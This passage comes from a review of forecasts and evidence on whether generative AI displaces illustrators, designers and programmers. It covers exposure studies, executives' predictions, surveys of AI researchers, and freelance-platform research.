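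There is no comparable test of whether an illustration suits a magazine article. When Chen's team trained a model to describe code in English, they also had no automatic way to grade its descriptions, so they graded 1,640 of them by hand.

Passing tests is a narrow measure of quality, however. *A Survey on Large Language Models for Code Generation* (2024) notes that test results depend heavily on the quality of the tests, and that automatic metrics often miss qualities such as consistent style. Chen's team cited an older system that repaired faulty programs by trial and error. Most of its repairs passed weak tests by deleting the function that didn't work.

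### The first Copilot experiment

Even correct code might not save a developer much time. In 2021 Chen and his co-authors expected Codex to have a limited effect on the cost of software, because engineers also spend time conferring with colleagues, writing specifications and upgrading old systems. The first controlled experiment with Copilot measured only coding.

For *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues recruited 95 programmers through the freelance platform Upwork in May and June 2022. They randomly assigned 45 to use Copilot and 50 to work without it. Everyone had to write a simple web server in JavaScript as quickly as possible, and pay ranged from $20 to $160 depending on speed. The clock stopped when the code passed twelve tests, which participants could see but not change.

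Thirty-five people in each group finished. They took an average of 71 minutes with Copilot and 161 minutes without it, a reduction of 55.8 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval was wide, from 21 to 89 percent. The result became known as "55 percent faster", which understates it, because taking 55.8 percent less time means completing about 2.3 times as many tasks per hour. Participants guessed that Copilot had raised their productivity by 35 percent.

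The task suited Copilot unusually well. The instructions called it a "toy" server, and it only had to read one piece of text and return another, without handling network traffic. Participants started from a short, clean template instead of a large system written by others. The researchers didn't assess the quality of the code, and three of the four worked for Microsoft or GitHub, which sold Copilot. The average times leave out the quarter of participants who never finished. The experiment is good evidence that Copilot could speed up a small, well-defined job in 2022, but poor evidence of its effect on a developer's working week. Studies of broader groups of developers have all found smaller gains, according to *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the research.

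### Frey and Osborne's reappraisal

By 2023 Frey and Osborne had reassessed their three obstacles to automation in light of the new systems and concluded that two had weakened but none had disappeared.

Social intelligence no longer protected remote work from automation. Frey and Osborne wrote that a machine could potentially do any task that could be done remotely. They expected companies to automate brief, impersonal transactions and to keep people for long relationships that depend on trust and on meeting in person. Work that recombines existing ideas had also become easier to automate, even though it takes some creativity. They thought AI could produce sequels but would not make conceptual leaps such as Marcel Duchamp's *Fountain*, a urinal that he presented as art, because nobody could have specified in advance what a program should optimise to arrive at it. The obstacle in physical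 work had changed least, because a mistake by a driverless car can kill someone, while a user can delete a bad paragraph of generated text.

Frey and Osborne still considered conceptual leaps safe from automation, but few commercial illustrators are paid to make them. They predicted lower pay rather than mass job losses, and compared generative AI to Uber. Satellite navigation meant that drivers no longer had to memorise a city's streets, so many more people could drive for a living. Frey's earlier research had found that drivers' hourly earnings fell by 10 percent when Uber entered a city, but the number of jobs did not fall. Frey and Osborne expected AI to help average writers and designers undercut more skilled ones in the same way. Demand would not grow enough to protect existing workers' pay, because people have limited time for watching and reading.

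They supported this forecast with three experiments, including the Copilot experiment, in which novices or weaker workers gained most from AI. The support was weak for programmers, since the link between less experience and a larger gain in the Copilot data narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.063). The argument about limited hours also fits films and novels better than packaging or advertisements, which businesses buy to sell other things, and it hardly applies to software.

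The comparison with Uber is also weak because every Uber trip still needed a driver, while a client with an image generator can do without an illustrator. Frey and Osborne came close to this objection with their example of lamplighters. When electric street lights first arrived, each had its own switch, and lamplighters faced competition from anyone who could flip it, even children. Then engineers began to control the lights from substations, and demand for lamplighters collapsed. Frey and Osborne thought a similar step for generative AI was unlikely in the near future. They expected little further improvement from just enlarging existing models, because developers had already used so much of the available text and because models still made things up.

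Coding systems have since gone far beyond that limit. Frey and Osborne had observed that AI does best "where we know what we want to optimise for", and that made-up answers might be fixable where a clear standard of truth exists. Unit tests provide such a standard for much of programming, but Frey and Osborne didn't make that connection and wrote that Copilot would not replace coders.

Their forecast for creative workers is easier to check than their 2013 scores because it covers pay and competition as well as jobs. If it is right, established illustrators and designers should earn less while more people enter the field. The forecast gives no date or size for the fall in pay. The paper calls pressure on the wages of many established creators "likely", while Frey (2023), in *Generative AI has potential to disrupt labour markets*, a summary for the university's website, says only that creative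 professionals "might" face lower wages.

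## Forecasts of 2022 to 2024: from exposed tasks to the end of professions

After the release of ChatGPT, many forecasts went much further than that of Frey and Osborne, who had expected lower pay. Some researchers counted the tasks that AI could speed up. Banks and consultants converted similar counts into numbers of jobs or sums of money. Several technology executives predicted the end of programming without basing this on any such count.

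### Counting exposed tasks

The most influential count came from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023). In the title, GPT stands for both generative pre-trained transformer, the type of model behind ChatGPT, and general-purpose technology, economists' term for a technology, such as the steam engine, that spreads through the whole economy. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI.

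They took 19,265 tasks from O*NET and asked of each whether a large language model, a system that produces text and code, could at least halve the time it takes without any loss of quality. Quality counted as equal if the person receiving the work would not notice or care that a model had helped. There were three possible answers:

- A task has no exposure (E0) if the model saves little time or makes the result worse.
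- It has direct exposure (E1) if ChatGPT or a similar tool can halve the time by itself.
- It has exposure through added software (E2) if the model alone is not enough, but software that someone could build on top of it would be. Image generators count as added software.

If E1 and E2 stand for the shares of an occupation's tasks with those labels, the occupation gets three scores:

α = E1

β = E1 + 0.5 × E2

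ζ = E1 + E2

An occupation with ten equally weighted tasks, two of them E1 and four E2, scores 20 percent on α, 40 percent on β and 60 percent on ζ.

The result depends heavily on the choice of score. By the human ratings, 3 percent of US workers had more than half of their tasks exposed on α, and up to 49 percent had at least half exposed on ζ. The widely quoted results, that 80 percent of workers had at least a tenth of their tasks exposed and 19 percent at least half, use β, which gives half credit for software that may not exist yet. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, call this weight "a choice that no data can settle" and note that researchers still use the 2023 scores in studies of employment.

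Most of the work remains even in a job with a high exposure score. Someone who divides her week equally among her tasks, and can do half of them in half the time with AI, saves a quarter of the week.

The ratings came from the researchers, contractors who had reviewed model outputs for OpenAI, and GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. People labelled 15 percent of tasks as directly exposed, and GPT-4 labelled 14 percent. The human and GPT-4 ratings agreed on α for 81 percent of tasks, but labels assigned at random in those proportions would agree on about 75 percent. The published figures imply that GPT-4 gave the same label to only about a third of the tasks that people had called directly exposed. The two sets of ratings matched better on ζ, and when averaged over whole occupations.

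Programming was the skill most closely linked to exposure. With other skills held equal, the predicted β score was 62 percentage points higher for an occupation where programming matters most than for one where it matters least. The difference for writing was 47 points. Writers and authors scored 82.5 percent on β in the human ratings. Web and digital interface designers, mathematicians and tax preparers scored 100 percent on ζ.

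Graphic designers had the second most variable scores of any occupation. The rubric probably explains much of this. If an image generator can halve the time for a drawing task but a text model can't, the task adds nothing to α, half a point to β and a full point to ζ. The method was built around language models, so it was much better suited to programmers and writers than to people who draw.

Eloundou and her co-authors gave no dates and did not distinguish between AI that helps workers and AI that replaces them. They did sketch one possible path, in which jobs become more precarious before they are fully automated, for example as writers turn freelance. Later users of the scores have not always kept to the original definition, which counts a task as exposed if a language model could halve the time it takes. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (Steele and Cruz, 2026) explains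 at length why exposure need not lead to job losses, but its table describes the 2023 measure as the share of tasks a language model can "fully automate", which is a much stronger condition.

### How Goldman Sachs reached 300 million jobs

Briggs and Kodnani (2023), economists at Goldman Sachs, also published *The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth* in March 2023. They too started from O*NET, but used its broad work activities, such as processing information, instead of individual tasks. They judged 13 of these activities to be open to automation by generative AI. O*NET rates how demanding each activity is in each occupation on a seven-point scale, and Briggs and Kodnani assumed that AI could manage activities up to level 4.

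They then weighted the activities by importance and difficulty to estimate how much of each occupation's workload AI could do, and ruled out automation in jobs with a lot of outdoor or physical work. They estimated that AI could do 25 percent of all US work. The share was 46 percent in office and administrative support, 44 percent in legal work, 29 percent in computer and mathematical occupations, 26 percent in arts, design, entertainment, sports and media, and 6 percent in construction. Extending the estimates to the rest of the world, they calculated that the equivalent of 300 million full-time jobs were exposed to automation.

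The word "equivalent" means that the calculation adds up parts of jobs, so four people who could each hand a quarter of their work to AI count as one full-time job. Suppose a studio employs 100 designers and AI takes over exactly 26 percent of their work. The studio could dismiss 26 of them and produce as much as before, or keep all 100 and produce 35 percent more (1 ÷ 0.74 ≈ 1.35) if clients wanted that much more design. We can't tell from the 26 percent figure which will happen. Steele and Cruz say it depends partly on how strongly demand responds to price and how easily the technology can replace human skill.

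Briggs and Kodnani estimated job losses from exposure by assuming that AI would replace workers in jobs where it could do at least half of the work and assist workers where it could do 10 to 49 percent. On that basis, they estimated that AI would replace 7 percent of US workers, assist 63 percent and leave 30 percent unaffected. The average exposures for computer workers and for arts and design, a group that includes sports coaches, both fall well inside the range in which AI assists, although individual occupations in these groups could exceed it.

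The cut-off at half is a convention. A firm can cut staff when AI does 20 percent of the work, if demand is flat, or keep everyone when it does 60 percent. The economists also expected most displaced workers to find other jobs eventually, and they forecast faster economic growth over the ten years after businesses had widely adopted AI, but they didn't say in what year that would be. News reports often said only that AI could replace 300 million jobs. They left out that this figure was reached by adding up parts of jobs, as well as the economists' estimate of how many jobs AI would assist.

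### Programmers

By then, *The End of Programming* (Welsh, 2023), an essay in the January 2023 issue of *Communications of the ACM*, had already predicted that people would largely stop writing programs. Matt Welsh, a computer scientist and former Harvard professor who had co-founded an AI company, argued that AI systems trained on examples would replace most software, and that AI would write any simple conventional programs people still needed. He stressed that he meant more than coding assistants taking over from programmers. He expected the idea of writing a program to become obsolete, and computer science to turn into the work of training and instructing models.

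Welsh based this on the progress of tools such as Copilot and on his long experience writing code. He gave no date or employment figure. His claim is about an activity, so it could come true without the occupation shrinking.

In a podcast interview in mid-2023, Emad Mostaque, then chief executive of Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, predicted that there would be no programmers in five years, or by 2028. Taken literally, this means the replacement of a whole occupation, and it is one of the few forecasts of the period that anyone can check by counting workers. But he did not say whether he meant all software developers or only the much smaller group of computer programmers.

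In July 2023 Mostaque told analysts from the bank UBS that outsourced coders in India up to "level three", a fairly junior grade, would be gone within a year or two, while French firms would never fire a developer, CNBC reported. He was more careful here than in his first forecast, because he specified a country and a level of seniority and recognised that employment law affects who loses a job. He presented no data or method for either forecast.

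Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, whose chips train and run most large AI models, told the World Government Summit in Dubai in February 2024 that everyone had for years said children should learn computer science, but that he now thought almost the opposite. He said the industry's job was to make computers that understood ordinary language, so that nobody had to program them. He recommended learning a field such as biology, farming or manufacturing instead.

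Huang's advice implies a long-range forecast about the value of programming skills, since a ten-year-old who took it in 2024 would finish university around 2036. He did not predict that developers would lose their jobs, and his remark that everyone was now a programmer could mean that more people will make software. All three men ran companies that stood to gain if customers believed them, though they also had a closer view of the technology than most economists.

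### Creative workers

Forecasts about creative work relied more on surveys and models. For *Future Unscripted*, the consultancy CVL Economics (2024) surveyed 300 executives and managers in the US entertainment industry in late 2023. Three quarters said generative AI had already helped their division eliminate, reduce or consolidate jobs. From the answers, CVL estimated that AI would disrupt about 204,000 entertainment jobs within three years. This included 118,500 jobs in film, television and animation, 21.4 percent of the total in those fields.

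CVL counted a job as disrupted if AI was likely to consolidate, replace or eliminate enough of its tasks, so a job could count even if the person kept it. The forecast is also about creative industries more than creative occupations. About a third of the respondents expected AI to affect sound editors and 3D modellers, and about a quarter expected it to affect graphic designers. The executives' answers are useful because they know their own hiring plans. But they answered just after long strikes by writers and actors, partly over AI, and the organisations that commissioned the survey, among them the Animation Guild and the Concept Art Association, were campaigning to protect artists from it.

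The International Confederation of Societies of Authors and Composers (CISAC), whose member societies collect royalties for creators, forecast income instead of jobs. In a December 2024 study for CISAC, the consultancy PMP Strategy estimated that 24 percent of music creators' revenue and 21 percent of audiovisual creators' revenue would be at risk by 2028, with a combined loss of €22 billion over five years. The model included losses from AI companies training on creators' works without paying for them and from AI output competing with human work.

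Only the second of these is displacement. The estimate counts unpaid licence fees from AI companies as a loss even for a composer who loses nothing to AI competition. It also requires a guess about what creators would have earned in 2028 without AI. It covers music, film and television, so it leaves out illustrators and graphic designers. CISAC published the study while calling for stronger legal protection, and the study assumed that existing rules would not change.

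The World Economic Forum's *Future of Jobs Report 2025*, published in January 2025, surveyed more than 1,000 large employers, who together employed over 14 million people in 55 economies. The Forum asked them how they expected the number of jobs in different roles to change between 2025 and 2030. Graphic designers ranked eleventh among the fastest-declining roles. Two years earlier, the Forum had described the occupation as growing moderately. The 2025 report suggested that generative AI might explain the change.

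By contrast, employers expected software and application developers to be among the fastest-growing roles. They expected automation to reach artists before software workers, as Altman had in 2022, but disagreed with Mostaque, who expected no developers to be left. The survey provides little information about freelancers because employers answered questions about their own staff.

### Expectations of growth or little change

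The Forum's employers were optimistic about software, and official US projections of the time also showed the number of software developers rising. Several of the more careful studies of the whole economy predicted much smaller effects than the headlines about Goldman Sachs suggested.

*Generative AI and Jobs* (Gmyrek, Berg and Bescond, 2023), an International Labour Organization study, used GPT-4 to score the exposure of tasks in occupations around the world. It then classified each occupation by the average and spread of its scores. If nearly all tasks scored high, it classed the occupation as open to automation. If some scored high and others low, it expected AI to assist the worker, who would still have to do the rest. The study estimated that 2.3 percent of world employment, about 75 million jobs, was open to automation and 13 percent, about 427 million jobs, to assistance. Clerical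 work was by far the most exposed. The 75 million figure counts whole jobs, whereas Goldman's 300 million adds up parts of jobs, so the two estimates contradict each other less directly than they seem to.

Acemoglu (2024), an economist at MIT, used the exposure scores in *GPTs are GPTs* to make a modest forecast in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*. He estimated that AI could affect about 20 percent of tasks, weighted by economic value. But a firm will automate a task only if that is cheaper than paying someone to do it, and an earlier study of computer vision had found this to be true for 23 percent of exposed tasks. He multiplied the two figures to forecast that AI would affect 4.6 percent of tasks within ten years. He estimated that this would raise total factor productivity, the output from given amounts of labour and capital, by no more than 0.66 percent over the decade.

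The argument depends mostly on the 23 percent figure, which is its weakest part when applied to artists and programmers. Computer vision systems like those in that study need expensive adaptation for each use, whereas a designer or developer could subscribe to a generative tool for a few dollars a month.

Others expected growth because they thought AI would create demand for human work. Tawil (2026), in *The AI Labor Debate*, includes the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and the economist David Autor among them, though Autor sees large-scale job creation as possible but not the default. According to Tawil, optimists and pessimists disagree about how soon AI will do many work tasks reliably and how strongly it will create new jobs. Most forecasts of the end of programming addressed only how soon AI would do the work.

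### What AI researchers expected

Surveys of AI researchers cover a longer period than any of these forecasts and used the same questions before and after 2022. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts led the three main ones. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the first, which 352 researchers answered in 2016. The second, the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (AI Impacts, 2022), received 738 responses and closed in August 2022, before ChatGPT's release. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the third, which received 2,778 responses in October 2023.

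Survey respondents estimated when particular tasks would become feasible. In the 2023 survey, a task counted as feasible when one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a system to do it within a year, if it chose to. Each respondent gave three estimates, such as the years by which the chance of feasibility would reach 10, 50 and 90 percent. The researchers fitted a smooth probability curve to each person's estimates, averaged the curves, and reported the year in which the average crossed 50 percent. These dates are forecasts of what AI could do, not of adoption or effects on jobs.

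In 2016 the respondents expected AI to write readable Python code for simple algorithms, such as sorting a list, by about 2024. By 2023 Grace and her co-authors had added the far more demanding task of building a website from scratch, including a secure payment system, without human help. The respondents gave AI at least an even chance of doing this by 2028.

The forecast dates for songs hardly changed after 2016. The forecast in the 2016 survey was about 2027 for both a song that experienced listeners could not distinguish from a new Taylor Swift song and a song good enough for the US Top 40. In 2023, respondents gave the imitation of a particular artist at least an even chance by 2028. For the Top 40 song, the discussion below *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* includes a rough reading of the 2022 median as five years, which again leads to 2027.

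The forecast for novels changed most. In 2016 the respondents did not expect AI to write a *New York Times* best-seller until 2049, more than twenty years after they expected it to drive a truck. Most researchers in the field evidently shared the belief that creative work would come late. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reported a date of 2034 from a separate 2019 survey, which worded many of the questions differently. By 2023 the date was about 2030, and AI Impacts reported that the expected wait had fallen by more than half since 2022. That implies a 2022 estimate of 2036 or later, so the respondents that summer may have expected a best-seller slightly later than those of 2019 did.

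After the releases of late 2022, the average forecast date for the 32 tasks in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys moved one year earlier. The dates for 21 tasks moved earlier and those for 11 moved later. Among respondents who had named years for fixed probabilities, the expected wait for an AI-written best-seller shortened by about six years, a statistically significant change. The waits for simple Python code and for both kinds of song shortened by about two and a half years, but those changes could be due to chance.

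The wording of a question could change a forecast as much as a year of progress. *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* reports that in the first survey, respondents asked when AI would have an even chance of producing a Top 40 song gave a median answer of ten years. Others were asked how likely this was within ten years, and their median answer was 27.5 percent, when it should have been about 50 percent to match the first group's. The published dates average over the two wordings because nobody knows which is more accurate.

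The biggest such gap is between tasks and occupations. In 2023 one group's combined forecast gave an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. Another group's forecast gave an even chance that every occupation would be fully automatable, in the same sense, by 2116. Grace and her co-authors called this surprising, since an occupation seems to be made of tasks. They suggested that the word "occupation" might make people think of physical work or actual adoption, although respondents were asked to consider only feasibility. The same gap had appeared in 2016 and 2022.

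None of the surveys included a question about when artists or software developers would be fully automatable. In 2023, however, respondents could name an occupation they expected to be among the last to be fully automatable. Computer and mathematical occupations received the most mentions, 91, and arts, design, entertainment, sports and media came fifth with 39. Respondents had just answered a question about AI researchers, which may have brought computer work to mind, and many named something close to their own job. Even so, a year after ChatGPT's release and several months after Mostaque's prediction, a good number of AI researchers still expected programmers or artists to be among the last.

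### The forecasts on record

The table lists the main forecasts in order of date, with the measure that each one used.

| Source and date | Claim | Measure | Due date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, 2016 survey | Even chance that AI writes simple algorithms in readable Python | Feasibility for a leading laboratory | 2024 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2016 survey | Even chance of an AI-written best-seller | Feasibility | 2049 |
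| Welsh, January 2023 | People largely stop writing programs | None given | None |
| Eloundou and colleagues, March 2023 | 19 percent of US workers have at least half of their tasks exposed | Tasks whose time AI could halve, with half weight for added software | None |
| Goldman Sachs, March 2023 | AI could do 26 percent of the work in arts and design, and the equivalent of 300 million full-time jobs worldwide | Share of workload | None |
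| Goldman Sachs, March 2023 | AI substitutes for 7 percent of US employment | Jobs in which AI could do at least half of the work | None |
| Mostaque, mid-2023 | No programmers | Headcount | 2028 |
| Mostaque, July 2023 | Outsourced coders in India up to level three are gone | Headcount | Mid-2025 at the latest |
| International Labour Organization, August 2023 | 2.3 percent of world employment is open to automation and 13 percent to assistance | Average and spread of task scores | None |
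| Grace and colleagues, 2023 survey | At least an even chance that AI builds a payment website and imitates a famous singer's new song | Feasibility | 2028 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 survey | Even chance of an AI-written best-seller | Feasibility | About 2030 |
| CVL Economics, January 2024 | AI disrupts about 204,000 US entertainment jobs | Jobs in which AI consolidates, replaces or eliminates enough tasks | 2026 |
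| Huang, February 2024 | Children no longer need to learn programming | None given | None |
| Acemoglu, 2024 | AI affects 4.6 percent of tasks | Tasks that are exposed and cheaper to automate, by economic value | About 2034 |
| CISAC, December 2024 | 24 percent of music creators' revenue and 21 percent of audiovisual creators' revenue is at risk | Income | 2028 |
| World Economic Forum, January 2025 | Graphic designers are among the fastest-declining roles and software developers among the fastest-growing | Employers' expected change in number of jobs | 2030 |

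## Freelance work since 2022: lost commissions in illustration, design and coding

Many forecasts of displacement gave no date, but if AI were to replace artists and programmers, freelancers would probably lose work first. An employer has to dismiss employees to replace them and may owe severance pay, while a client, as Ramp's *AI's first substitution* points out, can let a freelancer's contract run out and stop posting new ones.

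Freelancers also tend to sell single tasks, such as designing a logo or fixing a piece of code. An employed designer does such tasks too, but also attends meetings, answers emails and deals with clients. Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?* argues that early AI tools could automate some of this work but not replace the whole worker, so employment statistics might not show much at first. On a freelance marketplace, people often start several contracts a month, so a fall in demand is visible almost at once. "There is little friction in this marketplace," the researcher Xiang Hui told WashU Olin's *Study* (2023).

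The same features make freelance work a poor guide to what will happen to employees. A 10 percent fall in logo commissions is weak evidence of how many staff designers will lose their jobs, because few staff designers make only logos.

### Comparing exposed and unexposed freelancers

*The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (Hui, Reshef and Zhou, 2024) uses the public profiles of about 80,000 freelancers on Upwork, one of the largest online marketplaces for freelance work. The profiles list past jobs and earnings, and the researchers totaled these by month from January 2022 to April 2023. They treated design, image and art services as exposed to the image generators DALL-E 2 and Midjourney, and writing services as exposed to ChatGPT. The comparison group did work that these tools affected less, such as data entry and video editing.

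Comparing designers' earnings before and after a release would be misleading by itself, because earnings on the platform also rise and fall for reasons unrelated to AI. The researchers therefore used a method called difference-in-differences, which subtracts the comparison group's change from the exposed group's change:

effect = (A₁ − A₀) − (B₁ − B₀)

A is the average for the exposed group and B is the average for the comparison group. 0 means the period before the release and 1 means the period after it.

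Hui and his co-authors estimated that image generators reduced the monthly earnings of exposed freelancers by 5.2 percent. The average freelancer in their data earned about $200 a month on Upwork, so the loss was roughly $10. This loss is measured relative to a comparison group. If designers and the comparison group both started at $200, and the comparison group fell to $190 because clients were spending less on everything, a $10 loss from AI would mean that designers fell to $180. Half of the designers' $20 loss would have happened anyway, and the other half would be attributed to AI.

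The number of jobs fell by 2.1 percent. Freelancers started a job only once every two to three months on average, so this amounts to about one lost job a year for every ten freelancers. Earnings fell more than jobs, so the average job must have brought in around 3 percent less. Clients may have paid less for the same work or ordered less work per job. The results for writers after ChatGPT's release were nearly identical, with 2 percent fewer jobs and 5.2 percent lower earnings.

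All of this assumes that the two groups' averages would have changed by the same amount without AI. If start-ups had cut their design budgets in 2022 for some other reason, the method would wrongly attribute the effect to image generators. The data begin only three months before OpenAI announced DALL-E 2, which leaves little data for checking whether the two averages had been changing by similar amounts before then.

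Several other problems could make the estimate too low. Few clients could use DALL-E 2 in April 2022, so most had no image generator during the first months counted as "after" the release. ChatGPT may have taken some work from the comparison group later that year. The researchers also collected all the profiles in April 2023, so they missed anyone who had already closed an account, perhaps for lack of work. According to Brookings, the declines were still growing when the data ended.

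### Why job posts fell much more than jobs per freelancer

The effect looks several times larger when researchers count the jobs clients post. In *Who Is AI Replacing?*, Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2024) studied about 1.4 million job posts on one large international platform from July 2021 to July 2023. They found that posts for image work fell by 17 percent after the image generators appeared. Within eight months of ChatGPT's release, posts for writing and coding fell by 21 percent compared with posts for work that relies more on manual skills.

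The 21 percent figure combines writing and coding, so the fall in coding alone could have been smaller or larger. The figure also measures the fall relative to posts for manual work. If those posts had grown by 10 percent in the same months, posts for writing and coding would have fallen by only 13 percent.

Demirci and colleagues showed that fewer posts also meant more competition for each one. If posts fall by 21 percent and freelancers send as many proposals as before, each post attracts 27 percent more proposals. A programmer can therefore lose income even if the jobs she wins pay the same as before.

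The 17 percent fall in posts for image work and the 2.1 percent fall in jobs per freelancer measure different things. Many posts never lead to a contract, and the clients who switched to AI may have been the ones least likely to hire anybody. The two studies also used different comparison groups, and the data on job posts extend three months later, into the summer of 2023.

Freelancers who give up could also account for part of the gap. For example, 100 illustrators might share 100 jobs a month. If clients cut the number of jobs to 80 and 18 illustrators close their accounts, the remaining 82 have 0.98 jobs each, about 2 percent fewer than before, even though a fifth of the work has gone. Nobody knows how many people left Upwork for this reason. But a study of those who stayed will tend to understate how far the market shrank, so the job posts are probably the better guide to displacement.

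### Growing demand for AI-related and complex work

Since ChatGPT's release, demand has risen for some kinds of freelance work and fallen for others. In *Winners and losers of generative AI*, Teutloff, Einsiedler and colleagues sorted job posts from a leading platform into 116 groups of skills. They used GPT-4o to classify each group by whether a language model could substitute for the worker, complement the worker or do neither. Demand for substitutable skills, such as writing and translation, fell by 20 to 50 percent compared with the trend before ChatGPT. It fell most for jobs lasting one to three weeks, which fits the idea that small, self-contained tasks are the easiest to automate.

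In the complementary groups, demand for machine-learning programming grew by 24 percent, and demand for people who could build AI chatbots nearly tripled. Both are kinds of coding, so the fall that Demirci and her co-authors found doesn't apply to all freelance coding. Still, someone who used to write small scripts for shopkeepers can't necessarily start building machine-learning systems. Teutloff and colleagues found that demand for novices generally declined even in the complementary groups.

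Their estimates depend more on the earlier trend than a difference-in-differences estimate does. If demand for writing had grown unusually fast during the pandemic, a return to normal growth would look like a loss to AI. This is less of a concern for the growth in chatbot work, because a near tripling is hard to explain without ChatGPT. But chatbot work may have started from a very small base, in which case its growth would have replaced few of the lost writing jobs.

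Clients' spending has also moved towards larger projects. Stephany (2026) reports in *The more commodified your job, the more likely AI can do it* that simple design work suffered most, while the number of contracts worth more than $1,000 rose. Freelancers with AI skills earned about 40 percent more than others. Those skills probably don't explain the whole premium, since people who pick up new tools early may have earned more anyway.

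One of Upwork's competitors lost more than a quarter of its buyers between early 2023 and the end of 2025, according to The Financial Express' *How artificial intelligence is dismantling the freelancer economy's lower rungs*. Its revenue held up because the remaining buyers each spent much more. Clients moving their cheapest jobs to AI could explain this pattern, but so could the platform deliberately pursuing bigger customers.

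Researchers disagree more sharply about which freelancers lose most. Teutloff's and Stephany's results suggest that beginners and people who do simple work lose most. Hui and his co-authors found what they call suggestive evidence of the opposite on Upwork, where freelancers with better reviews and longer records lost more jobs and income than others in the same occupation. Their explanation is that AI lets a mediocre freelancer deliver work close to that of a top one, so clients see less reason to pay extra for a reputation.

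Both findings could be true, because Hui's team compared people within an occupation, while the others compared kinds of work. Demand for complete brand designs may rise in the same year that a highly rated logo designer loses commissions to a cheaper rival who uses an image generator. The studies also cover different periods, and Hui's data end in April 2023, when clients were only beginning to try these tools.

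His result supports part of Frey and Osborne's 2023 forecast, that AI would help average writers and designers undercut better ones. They also expected more people to enter the field, but his study can't test that because it looked at profiles that already existed.

### Marketplaces for finished pictures

Illustrators and photographers also sell finished images through stock libraries, where clients buy a licence instead of commissioning a picture. In December 2022 a large stock-image marketplace announced that artists could sell AI-generated images there if they labelled them. The site kept AI images out of certain markets, so *Generative AI in Equilibrium* (Goldberg and Lam, 2025) could compare markets that admitted them with markets that did not. The abstract of a talk by Goldberg describes this design (Ryan Institute, *AI & Innovation Speaker Series*, 2026).

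This comparison is easier to interpret than the ones on freelance platforms because the same company ran both kinds of market at the same time. Labels also show which images are AI-generated, whereas on Upwork nobody can tell whether a designer lost a client to Midjourney.

Where the site allowed AI images, the total number of images for sale rose sharply and the number made without AI fell sharply, according to a Stanford Graduate School of Business account of the research. Buyers tended to choose the AI images. Goldberg and Lam concluded that generative AI was likely to crowd out other producers, although buyers gained from greater variety, higher quality and more competition.

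The number of human-made images can fall even if just as many artists are earning money. Some artists may have begun to use AI, so their new pictures would count as AI-generated. Others may have stopped uploading pictures that rarely sold. But buyers' preference for AI images suggests that artists who kept working without AI lost sales.

Kim, Jin and Lee (2026) found a similar withdrawal on Pixiv, a website where artists post pictures in the style of Japanese comics and animation. Most established artists there did not take up AI as their main tool, and the researchers studied this group. After the launch of a prominent image generator, illustrators in the group uploaded significantly fewer pictures, while comic artists changed their habits less. The researchers attribute the difference to the fact that comics need a consistent style from one picture to the next, which was difficult to achieve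 with image generators.

They also found that viewers bookmarked illustrations less often after the launch. Illustrators use Pixiv mainly to build an audience, so uploads and bookmarks don't measure income directly. But an illustrator with fewer followers may find it harder to get commissions later, and a study of commissions alone would not link that loss to AI.

### Ramp's data on company spending

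Payment data could show whether clients now spend on AI the money they used to spend on freelancers. *Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) used payments to freelance marketplaces and AI companies from 2021 to 2025 to measure whether firms were replacing labour with AI. The data came from customers of Ramp, which sells software for managing company spending and employs Ryan Stevens as its director of applied science.

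The share of spending on marketplaces such as Upwork and Fiverr fell from 0.66 percent in the last quarter of 2021 to 0.14 percent in the third quarter of 2025, according to beSpacific's *Payrolls to Prompts*, a summary of the paper. The share spent on AI model providers such as OpenAI and Anthropic rose from zero to 2.85 percent. For a firm with a $1 million budget, these changes would mean $5,200 less for freelancers and $28,500 more for AI.

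Most of the AI money can't have come from freelance budgets, because the increase is more than five times the decrease. It is unclear from these figures whether firms stopped using freelancers because of AI. The comparison starts a year before ChatGPT, when the pandemic had made remote work unusually popular, so some of the fall might have happened anyway. The share spent on freelancers can also fall without any freelancer losing income. If a firm keeps paying its illustrator $6,600 a year while its budget grows from $1 million to $4 million, the illustrator's share falls from 0.66 to 0.17 percent.

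To make a convincing case for substitution, one would have to show that the firms that cut freelance spending also adopted AI for the same kind of work. Even then, a firm in financial trouble might drop its freelancers and try AI in the same quarter. The totals also combine illustrators and programmers with every other kind of freelancer, and they leave out those whom clients hire directly. Ramp's customers may be quicker to adopt AI than the average company, and Ramp benefits commercially when businesses worry about their spending.

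### What illustrators report

Many illustrators get their commissions from publishers, magazines and agents, so platform data don't cover this work. Payroll data don't cover it either, and surveys are often the only source.

The Association of Illustrators, a professional body in the UK, surveyed 549 illustrators in 2026. Forty-six percent had lost work because a client chose to use generative AI, up from 32 percent in 2025, according to a summary in the Chinese newspaper *Beijing News* (2026). More than half said their income from illustration had fallen in the previous 12 months. Among those who knew they had lost work to AI and could estimate the amount, more than half had lost at least £2,500 over the year, and nearly a quarter had lost at least £10,000.

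The survey also covered changes in the work that remained. Sixty-two percent had received AI-generated images in a client's brief or reference material, and 36 percent had been asked to copy, alter or redraw an AI image. Thirty-one percent had been pressured to accept lower fees, and 27 percent had been told to deliver faster. A count of jobs would not show these changes, because an illustrator who redraws an AI image for half her usual fee still has a commission, even though AI has taken over part of the task.

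The Association of Illustrators invited survey responses through an open link. In its invitation, *AI and the Future of Illustration*, it asked people to share the survey with agents, educators, graduates and creative networks, and said it would use the results for campaigning and in talks with the government. It also asked to hear from people whom AI had not affected at all, but they had less reason to spend ten minutes on the questions.

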